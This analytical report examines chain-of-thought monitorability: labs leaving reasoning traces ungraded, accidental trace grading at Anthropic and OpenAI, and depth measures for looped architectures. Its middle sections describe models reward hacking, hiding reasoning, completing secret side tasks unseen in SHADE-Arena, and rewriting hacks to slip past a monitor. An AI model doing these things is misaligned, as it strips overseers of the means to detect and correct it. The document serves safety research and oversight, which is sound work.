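The most direct disadvantage of leaving traces ungraded is losing the improvement that grading them could bring. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the agent trained against the monitor was more capable than the baseline agent, and for a time no less honest. The researchers note that there may be no other way to get those gains. However, nobody has published an estimate of the equivalent loss for a frontier model, and earlier studies comparing grading reasoning with grading results had conflicting findings on whether grading reasoning improves capability at all.

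R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in January 2025, tended to mix languages in its traces. DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the traces easier to read. The result shows that making traces more readable can reduce capability, though DeepSeek did this by grading the traces, which OpenAI's policy forbids. It also shows that a company may accept slightly lower performance for readable reasoning simply to please its users.

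OpenAI's December 2025 study contains the most careful work on what developers give up to keep models monitorable. The researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in pretraining, the text-prediction stage, about a hundredfold. They gave every model the same reinforcement learning tasks in maths, science and coding, then ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort, which determines how long it thinks. They could then compare the monitorability of large and small models that were equally capable.

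They measured monitorability with a score called G-mean². In its standard form, this multiplies the share of positive cases that a monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

The study found that a company planning to run a large model at low effort could often run a smaller model at higher effort instead. The smaller model would be much easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but would need more computing power for each answer. OpenAI calls both the extra computing power and the small loss of capability a monitorability tax, which varies with the size of the models and the level of effort. The researchers trained each model only once, which may explain why the medium-sized one did not fit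 the trend, and they did not count the time that users would spend waiting for a smaller model to finish.

A company would incur this tax if it deployed a smaller model that reasons at greater length, but not merely by leaving traces ungraded. OpenAI wrote that accepting such a tax may become necessary as models improve and people use them in higher-stakes settings, but did not claim to have chosen a smaller model for this reason. The study therefore shows that greater monitorability involves a tradeoff and roughly how a company could achieve it, but provides no evidence that OpenAI's existing policy has had a major downside.

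Ungraded reasoning traces may also be unsuitable to show customers, even when the final answer is acceptable. Baker and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help making a dangerous chemical. The model might write out some of the relevant information while considering the request, then refuse. A company that wants to show customers the model's reasoning must either train the traces to follow its usage policies, which risks making them less useful for monitoring, or have another model summarise them. A summary preserves the original for monitors but gives customers less than the full reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

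Reading traces at scale is also expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's expanded controls, including wider monitoring of reasoning, carried a substantial overhead. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they have to halt the process that triggered it. A company could avoid this expense by leaving traces unread as well as ungraded. The spending suggests that OpenAI now regards the traces as a working safeguard, whereas in 2024 it described monitoring mostly as a future option.

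### The motives and the four conditions

OpenAI had three motives for hiding the trace: protection against copying, concern for the user's experience, and the wish to monitor the model. Only the wish to monitor the model also explains why OpenAI left the trace ungraded. The company leaves the trace alone to keep it informative, and hides it so that nobody has a reason to tidy it up. Protection against copying is a good commercial reason to hide traces, but a company worried only about copying could still grade them first. A company concerned about the user's experience could either hide an untidy trace or grade it until it was fit to show.

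This makes safety a more convincing motive for the training policy than for the product design. Commercial interest also plays a part, because a monitor that reads traces helps engineers find faults in training environments, and a model that learns to cheat on tests is a worse coding product. Staff who cared only about product quality might therefore want informative traces. But they would have less reason to ban grading traces altogether, and might accept some risk to the traces for the early gains that Baker and colleagues observed.

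The policy clearly had a real alternative, which is the first condition for saying that a lab chose a design because it is easier to align. OpenAI's researchers trained a model with a version of that alternative, and DeepSeek used a mild form of trace grading in a model it released. This is much stronger evidence than there would be if the alternative were an architecture that nobody had made to work at scale.

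OpenAI's decision to leave reasoning traces ungraded probably meets the second condition, that alignability actually influenced the choice. OpenAI gave the safety argument when it released o1, before it had any violations to explain, and has given the same argument ever since. None of the commercial motives is as direct a reason to leave traces ungraded. But if its engineers expected little benefit from grading traces, OpenAI might have left them ungraded even without the safety argument.

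That doubt also affects the third condition, because if the method promised little benefit, OpenAI lost little by giving it up. The early gains in the experiment suggest that it did lose something, and hiding the trace made the product less useful to some customers. But hiding the trace also protected OpenAI from copying, so the company may have gained more than it lost by doing so. On the published evidence, OpenAI has accepted a disadvantage of unknown size, which meets the condition only weakly.

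On the fourth condition, OpenAI has maintained its policy against grading reasoning traces for two years and has recommended it to the rest of the industry. No rival is known to have gained a large advantage in that time by grading its traces, so OpenAI has not yet had to keep the policy under heavy competitive pressure. But engineers in a busy training programme reuse graders and build new environments quickly, and in several runs the reward system received the traces despite the policy.

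## Whether labs kept reasoning traces out of training

A lab needs working software as well as a policy to keep reasoning traces out of the reward. After each of a model's attempts at a task, called an episode, a program sends a record of the attempt to a scorer. If the program fails to remove the trace first, the scorer accidentally grades it too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found such accidental grading in the training of recent models.

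Showing the trace to a grader does harm only if the trace can change the score. Code that only checks the result of a task, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, will give the same reward whatever the model wrote in its trace. But a language model that grades the whole attempt may lower the score because the trace contains a plan to cheat, which puts the same kind of pressure on the trace as the monitor's verdict did in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

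### Anthropic's statements and errors

Anthropic seems to have adopted a practice similar to OpenAI's during 2025. When it trained Claude Opus 4 that year, the system overseeing the model's behaviour could see the model's reasoning traces. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities, because Anthropic does not seem to have decided whether it wanted to avoid training on traces. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR with clarifying this. METR had reviewed a pilot report on Opus 4's sabotage risk, which Anthropic (2025) finalised in October.

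Anthropic stated in a note dated 5 December 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Two months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it explained that parts of the training process for earlier models could in principle have penalised some kinds of unwanted content in the chain of thought, and that it had not used those parts for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It did not name the earlier models, so the date of the change is uncertain.

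The same system card contains the first admission of a technical error, which let the trace affect the reward in fewer than one in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately from later in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The trace could easily affect a grader's score in such cases, because it may cover dangerous details before the model settles on how to answer.

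In a separate report that month on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. In an April 2026 risk update on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed a second and much larger error. In some training environments, the code that calculated rewards had access to the reasoning traces. The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In April, Anthropic worded its assurance more cautiously, writing that it does not "generally" train models in ways that directly shape how their reasoning looks.

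The February assurance was therefore wrong about the model it covered. Redwood says the error went unnoticed for a long time, and there is no sign that Anthropic knew about it in February. Anthropic could have stated its policy honestly in the report without knowing whether every environment followed it.

Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, though Redwood Research later applied it to all three models. Anthropic does not explain what caused the error or how staff found it, and its account notes a redaction there to protect intellectual property. Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic probably build training environments in parallel, that any of them can make this mistake, and that perhaps nobody was responsible for making sure none did.

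Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it thinks some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets, or to reason without writing its reasoning down, is plausible. In some of the affected episodes, the trace went to preference models, which predict human ratings, and Anthropic accepts that this would have put some pressure on the traces. The reward code therefore did not ignore the traces in every episode.

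One of two Anthropic tests that bear on the question looks for hidden codes. For Opus 4.6, researchers took 11,000 transcripts of the model solving maths problems and trained a base model on either the original traces or reworded versions. They then compared the trained models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each question. Rewording would have destroyed any information hidden in the choice of words and lowered the scores, but the scores did not drop. Anthropic reports the same result for Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that neither model uses a private code in mathematics. But a model that learns from a grader's disapproval is more likely to leave things out of its trace, and rewording the trace cannot reveal what is missing.

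The other test, SHADE-Arena, measures concealment more directly by having the model complete a secret side task alongside its main one while a monitor watches. On attempts with long traces, Mythos Preview succeeded without being caught about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for previous models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its trace. A more capable model might have improved this much without any accidental grading, so the result does not show what effect the error had. Comparing Mythos Preview with a copy trained without the error would be much more informative, but retraining a frontier model is expensive.

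Anthropic tries to keep its other monitoring tools out of training too, including those that read a model's internal activity. An experiment with its training monitor shows why. Researchers took transcripts of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every hack as a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that level. Anthropic considers the second setup an unrealistically hard test of the monitor because it does not train models against the monitor, so it is important that its software actually keeps the monitor separate from training.

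### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood's main argument is that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the first error in Opus 4.6, so that traces could not reach the reward again. Redwood worries that Anthropic's safety assessments depend on keeping many things separate from training, and that a company that cannot reliably do this for traces may fail elsewhere. It does not think these particular accidents made current models dangerous, but it expects such mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI systems, which tend to do well on whatever training might check and could miss a fault like this one.

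The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward system received. If 8% of episodes exposed the trace, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. But the inspector would have to know that a visible trace was a fault, and there might be no representative sample before the first full training run. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. A developer could search for rare cases automatically by changing only the trace in an episode and checking whether the reward changes.

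Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are guesses by outsiders, who may underestimate how hard it is to change a large company's training software. Even ten times as much work would be small compared with the effort of training a frontier model.

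Redwood also partly defends Anthropic, noting that the company did not rely much on readable traces for the claims in its risk report, so preserving them was not a top priority. Redwood expects it to take more care over the parts of its safety plan that matter more. Anthropic's own reports support this account. In February and April it wrote that it had little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons. It added that monitoring this text is not generally a reliable way to detect attempted harm.

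OpenAI's researchers give traces a much larger role than Anthropic does. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026), published the same month as Anthropic's risk update, calls the ability to monitor the chain of thought an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Anthropic expects less of traces, which makes its lapse easier to understand but also weakens the idea that leaving them ungraded was a defining choice in how it built Claude.

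### OpenAI's disclosure

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning traces out of training. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. It had built a system that automatically detects training on traces, run it on past training runs, and found that graders had been able to see the traces in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models.

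The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. According to Redwood, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes in GPT-5.4 Thinking. That is a smaller share than Mythos Preview's 8%, but neither company publishes the size of its training runs, so the numbers of affected episodes can't be compared.

OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. First, it compared graders that could see the trace with graders that could not, and found no measurable effect on the rewards. Second, it tracked the models' monitorability scores, using the measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), and found that they stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. Third, it described experiments that deliberately exposed traces to grading to see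 how much exposure makes a model's traces less revealing. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

OpenAI sent Redwood a draft of its findings before publishing them, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Learning about the accident had made the reviewer think the models were riskier to deploy, and the evidence removed about 80% of that added concern. The evidence makes a large, obvious effect unlikely. The remaining concern is that all three tests could have missed a small or narrow effect.

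The comparison of graders, for example, can detect only fairly large differences. OpenAI found that a grader that saw the trace agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders with slightly different instructions, neither of which saw the trace, agreed with each other. Suppose those two disagree on 3% of episodes, a figure Redwood uses for illustration. If seeing the trace changed the score in another 1%, that effect could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary disagreement between graders.

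Redwood also describes a case that the monitorability score might miss. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model mentions in its trace that it wants power for itself, and the grader gives it a lower reward for saying so. The penalty would apply in 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (Redwood gives 150 in a million, which would fit a rate of 1%.) The model might learn never to mention the goal, while its traces stayed just as informative about everything else and its monitorability score did not change.

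A monitor would probably still detect such a model trying to do something harmful, because its trace would still describe what it was doing. But OpenAI would lose early evidence that the model had a bad goal. Redwood thought it plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that accidental grading had suppressed such evidence. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they also considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

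Fifteen episodes in a million could still amount to a lot of training, because frontier runs are huge. Redwood guessed that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have covered ten trillion tokens. If the trace changed the score in 1% of the affected episodes, these would contain about 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more reinforcement learning than researchers have used in almost any published study of how quickly traces deteriorate. OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, but they looked at properties such as how confident the traces sound. A rare admission might disappear after much less training, and Redwood wanted OpenAI to test for that directly.

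How reassuring this is depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. OpenAI added information to its post to answer Redwood's most important questions, but some claims still rested on evidence it did not share. Redwood's reviewer thought the post would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking evidence. Even so, OpenAI let a critic examine its argument before publication and changed the text in response, which gives readers a better basis for judging its claims than an unreviewed statement would.

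### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published any policy on grading the reasoning traces of its Gemini models. Some of its researchers signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues, but that does not reveal how the company trains its own models. It may grade the traces routinely or not at all. Google DeepMind has not disclosed any accidental grading, but a company that has never promised to leave traces ungraded has no lapse to report, so it cannot be counted as an example of restraint.

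### Pressure from older models and from graded answers

Even without bugs in the reward code, training would have put some pressure on these models' reasoning traces. Before reinforcement learning begins, Anthropic trains each new Claude model to imitate transcripts from earlier ones, including their reasoning. For Opus 4.6, most of these transcripts came from Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the earlier models had learned from still older ones in the same way, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of leaving certain thoughts unwritten could therefore pass from one model to the next, and fixing the reward code would not remove it. Traces affected by the recent accidents could also become training examples for future models.

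Anthropic deliberately filtered some of the transcripts it used for Mythos Preview with tools that could read the reasoning, and it lists this as an exception to its rule against training on traces. If such a filter discards transcripts in which a model reasons about doing something wrong, a new model trained on the rest may learn to behave better, or it may learn to leave such reasoning out of its traces. Anthropic does not describe what these filters removed, so it is hard to say how much they mattered.

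OpenAI also trains some models on the outputs of previous ones, and Redwood worries that this makes old faults hard to remove. A reader who commented on Redwood's review suspected that imitation could be harmful even when the older model's traces were reliable, because the new model might learn to make its reasoning look nice instead of learning to write down its misaligned thoughts. The reader thought this would probably matter little if the imitation came before reinforcement learning, which would have time to reshape the traces.

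Training on answers can also affect Claude's reasoning traces, because the models occasionally write text resembling their private reasoning in the visible part of a response. Graders are allowed to score that part and may prefer it to be friendly and tidy. Anthropic acknowledges that the model could carry this style over to its real traces and mention secrets less often. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it suggested that this overlap and the inherited transcripts might explain why its newer models do not reliably mention a side task in their reasoning.

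Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that these indirect effects are larger than those of the accidents. He guesses that Claude's traces reveal significantly less of its reasoning than OpenAI models' traces do of theirs. He thinks this is largely because Anthropic's training has in effect penalised traces that reveal the model's reasoning, mainly through the blurred line between reasoning and answer. In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood likewise warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading, since preventing it may not be enough to keep traces informative.

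Leaving reasoning traces out of the reward is probably the easiest part of protecting them, so doing so is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears. Preventing training from affecting the traces indirectly is harder. To start each model without its predecessors' transcripts, a company would need another source of good examples, and no company can sell a model without training its answers.

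### Intention, execution and priority

There is reasonable evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI both intended to leave reasoning traces ungraded when the errors occurred. Both companies published errors that outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering, even though the disclosures were embarrassing and Anthropic's contradicted an assurance it had given two months earlier. Nobody has produced evidence that either company exposed the traces on purpose to make a model more capable. Opus 4 is a different case because Anthropic may not yet have firmly decided to leave traces ungraded.

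Both companies carried out the policy poorly. A company that cares about a rule should test whether its software follows it, especially when many teams write that software. OpenAI built such a test and searched its old runs with it, as one would expect from a company that valued the policy, but it found the problem only after it had trained the affected models. Anthropic had a warning from a small error in Opus 4.6, yet a larger error of the same general kind affected that model and two others. Redwood thinks OpenAI's automatic detection may solve this particular problem at OpenAI, but both companies still need ways to stop similar mistakes before they reach several frontier models.

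Anthropic relies on traces only a little, which explains why it might have put less effort into protecting them. In the Mythos Preview update, it argues that if a topic does not appear legibly in the model's reasoning text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. This is one reason Anthropic thinks the model would struggle to carry out complex tasks covertly. Accidental grading makes the model more likely to leave a topic out of its traces, though not necessarily better at working without them, so Anthropic reports only moderate confidence that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. OpenAI's safety case relies more on traces, so an equally serious loss of monitorability would leave it with more to replace.

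## Why standard transformers must reason in text, and how that is measured

Leaving reasoning traces ungraded is useful only if the model writes its reasoning down. A standard transformer has to do this on hard tasks because of how information moves through its layers. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in July 2025, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood Research have since used it to define a number that a developer can calculate before training a model.

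### Why long reasoning passes through the text

In a transformer, each layer works on the output of the layer below it, and attention lets it read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up the layers or across to later tokens, but it can return to a lower layer only through a token that the model writes. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of steps must pass through written tokens, which serve as the model's working memory.

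Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If each step takes one layer and there is no shortcut, a 100-layer transformer can complete at most 100 steps before it has to write something down. Making the network wider would not help, because width only adds parallel calculations. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a theoretical paper from 2024, likewise finds that writing out intermediate steps lets transformers do serial computation they otherwise could not.

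This shows that some of the reasoning on a hard task goes through the trace, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words as people do, because they first learned to predict human text. Even so, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally.

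The argument also applies only to tasks that need long reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its thoughts, but only because it tends to, and further training could weaken that tendency. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long reasoning, though they treat this as an open question. As models learn to do more within a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

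### What the signatories asked of developers

The paper has 41 authors, 22 of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These 22 include Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The two lead authors came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which studies AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among four experts who endorsed the paper. All the authors signed as individuals, so they did not commit their employers to anything.

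Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them alongside other evaluations when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But Korbak and colleagues also thought a small loss of monitorability could be worth accepting for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They wanted more research on hybrid designs that do some reasoning internally and keep some of it visible.

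The paper recommends only that a company consider the loss and record its decision. It does not ask developers to reject any architecture, so the "redline" that Steven Adler described in September 2026 is stricter than anything in the paper.

### Google DeepMind's measure of hidden reasoning

A developer that wants to weigh the loss needs a way to compare architectures. Counting layers works badly because new designs may have no obvious equivalent of a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses a measure from complexity theory. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, and Lindner and Shah also signed the 2025 paper.

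Their method treats the network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations that each combine two numbers or transform one. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding n numbers has a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, which is log₂ n rounded up.

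Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C of permitted size, of the longest path in C.

The size limit rules out a giant table that stores the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but impossibly large. Finding the minimum depth for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound.

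The researchers then mark the points in the computation that people can interpret, such as the tokens a model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one such point and the next. A standard transformer's opaque serial depth is therefore no greater than the depth of its deepest single pass, even when it writes a very long trace.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the one with one billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. They also published a program that produces an estimate in seconds, though its results for these models are about 28% higher than the hand calculations.

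The measure also shows how depth grows as developers scale up different designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values that represent each token, T is the number of tokens and K is the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent blocks that process tokens in order | (L + T) × log D |
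| Latent reasoning, with internal numbers in place of written thoughts | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

Doubling the length of the text adds only about one operation per attention layer to a standard transformer's depth, whereas doubling the number of latent reasoning steps doubles the total depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can still follow a model's reasoning in its trace. This is the three researchers' recommendation, not Google DeepMind policy.

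### Redwood's rule for what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest ways to decide but leave the choice to the user. Redwood Research proposed a more specific rule in September 2026, under which a model's intermediate text counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it from human-readable material, such as prose, code or images.

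Developers can break the rule by adding new symbols that mean nothing to humans, by blending several candidate words into one input, or by training a model to use ordinary words as a code for its internal numbers. Coconut, an experimental method from Meta, breaks it by feeding the network's final internal state back in as the next input instead of a word, so a thousand steps have 1,000 times the depth of one pass.

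Redwood also assigns a high depth to DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model released in 2026. Text diffusion models write a whole passage at once and revise it over several steps. Their depth stays low if they pass only words from one step to the next, but DiffusionGemma also passes internal numbers. Other Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often interpret those numbers. Redwood doubts that methods for doing this can fully replace reading reasoning traces. The release shows that Google DeepMind does not avoid all opaque designs, but it is weak evidence of how the company would build its most capable models.

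For a standard transformer, Redwood gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

Hidden size (D in the earlier table) is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. Most of the depth comes from long sums, and the depth of a sum grows with the logarithm of the number of terms. Four of the sums in each layer run over the hidden size or a fixed multiple of it, and attention adds another over the tokens in the text. The 17 is made up of 7 for the usual size of an attention head (about 128 values), 2 because part of each layer is typically four times as wide as the hidden size, and 8 for other operations.

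The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a maximum sequence length of 32,768. The approximation gives a depth of 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 that Redwood calculated by working through the architecture in detail. Google DeepMind's figure for the same model is 4,490, mainly because Redwood allows more computation in each operation. Depths can therefore be meaningfully compared only if they were calculated in the same way.

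### A worked example

Three hypothetical models each have a hidden size of 16,384 (2¹⁴) and a sequence length of about a million tokens (2²⁰), so each layer has a depth of 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93.

| Illustrative model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary layers | 100 × 93 | 9,300 |
| 20 ordinary layers and a 40-layer block that runs three times | (20 + 3 × 40) × 93 | 13,020 |
| The first model with 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 1,000 × 9,300 | 9,300,000 |

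Redwood says that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The looped model is 40% deeper than the ordinary one but still below 17,000. Running the block a fourth time would bring its depth to 16,740, and a fifth time would bring it to 20,460. The latent reasoning model would exceed 17,000 on its second step and reach nearly 550 times that depth by its last.

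Depth therefore clearly separates extended latent reasoning from the models companies use now, but it provides no obvious cutoff for looped models. A depth limit of 17,000 would allow the three-loop model, which a ban on loops would exclude.

Redwood finds that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights they use for each token. From this and trends in training compute, it estimates that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Looping could bring the same increase in a single release, so even if GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4, as OpenAI says, the change could be substantial by historical standards.

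### What depth leaves out

Depth does not reflect training pressure. A model's depth would stay the same if a company trained it until its trace became garbled or misleading, or taught it to fit several steps of reasoning into one pass. A low depth would therefore offer no reassurance about the accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI. Redwood accepts this limitation because it wants a number that developers can calculate while they are still choosing an architecture, and it recommends using depth alongside tests of monitorability.

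Some models also have high depth for harmless reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales a small set of numbers at two points in each of its 61 layers. Each round adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But the rescaling handles only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned weights, so it could not support dangerous reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition and suggests that companies explain such exceptions when they report their figures. Kimi K3, another open model, is a harder case because Redwood is somewhat concerned about the extra depth from its unusual form of attention, though less than it would be about the same depth from additional layers.

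A looped model can also do much more hidden reasoning than its number of loops suggests. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores some of its internal results for earlier tokens in a cache. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a looped design in which several loops share the same cache slots to save memory. With ten loops and five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. When the model processes the next token, its first loop can then read the result of the previous token's sixth loop, so information passes from a later loop to an earlier one without going through the text.

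In such a model, the hidden chain can grow with every token, even if the tokens are meaningless filler. The figure of 13,020 for the invented looped model applies only if the model has no shared cache of this kind. To reassure outsiders, a company would therefore have to explain how its model's cache works as well as how many loops the model uses.

Measuring depth can also miss the danger of many AI agents working together. If agents exchange internal numbers instead of text, they can do a large amount of unreadable computation in parallel without making the longest chain much longer. For this case, Redwood suggests tracking the total computation that agents perform without communicating in readable text.

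### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The main American AI companies already had shared advice on architecture when Redwood published its measure. In *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*, dated 27 January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, tells developers, "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning". It advises them to keep this preference, and to treat the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning, until interpretability methods can provide a similar level of insight.

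The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), Google's representative is from Google DeepMind. The advice therefore comes from a body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the three labs that talk most about alignment.

The Forum's membership criteria do not require companies to follow its briefs. To join, a company must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews can delay a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. The Forum also acknowledges that other considerations may override its recommendations, and its list of publications includes no later paper on the subject.

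The words "all else equal" limit the advice further. A company can follow it by choosing the more readable of two equally capable and equally cheap designs, but that choice would not meet the third condition for choosing a design because it is easier to align, since the company gives up nothing. Another passage in the Forum's brief goes a little further, suggesting that developers might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its trace much harder to read. The Forum offers this only as an example and doesn't say how large a gain would justify the loss. A member could therefore adopt a much more efficient looped model and still claim to have followed the brief, even though there had been a warning from within the industry about the effect on oversight.

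## GPT-6 Astra and the move to recurrent depth

The Frontier Model Forum published its advice in January 2026. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI, a member of the Forum, had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth. Few public cases so closely resemble the invented company's choice between a readable design and a more efficient one.

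### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token, using the same weights each time. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The Information compared OpenAI's technique to a later version, which Geiping and colleagues described in 2025. Their model has 3.5 billion weights and works in three stages.

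1. Two input layers turn the text so far into an internal representation, e.
2. A block of four layers takes e together with a working state s, which starts as random numbers, and produces a new state. The block then runs again on e and the new state. In symbols, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), where R is the block and i counts the loops.
3. After r loops, two output layers turn the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

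Each token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, where r is the number of loops. That is 36 layers with eight loops and 260 with 64, although the model stores weights for only eight layers.

A looped model still writes a chain of thought, because it produces text one token at a time like any other transformer. Looping changes how much the model can compute before each token.

| Model | Layers that repeat | Loops | Layers each token passes through |
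|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | All 22 | 2 | 44 |
| ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | All 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 4 of 8 | Adjustable, for example 8, 32 or 64 | 36, 132 or 260 |

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that the same weights would work with different numbers of loops. Whoever runs the finished model can choose how many to use. An ordinary transformer doesn't allow this because adding layers requires training more weights.

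Some researchers worry more about loops than about extra layers for this reason. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post from the day after The Information's report, raises the possibility that OpenAI trained Astra to use many loops and then restricted it to a few. It also notes that a developer could save compute by doing most of the training at a low loop count and raising the count near the end. A very deep looped model therefore seems much more likely to appear than an equally deep ordinary one.

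More loops do not always help. Geiping and colleagues' model stopped improving at common-sense sentence completion after about eight loops, though it kept improving on school maths problems and programming tasks. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B settled on two loops because adding more brought small gains and made training slower and less stable.

### What looping saves

In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) writes that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He does not name the studies behind this range, and Raschka describes a much smaller reduction. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. The looped version needs less memory for its weights, but its cache still has to store separate results for each pass. Nanbeige's developers halved the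 cache by sharing it between passes, but the model performed worse. They released the version with separate caches, which also avoids the longer hidden chains that a shared cache may allow.

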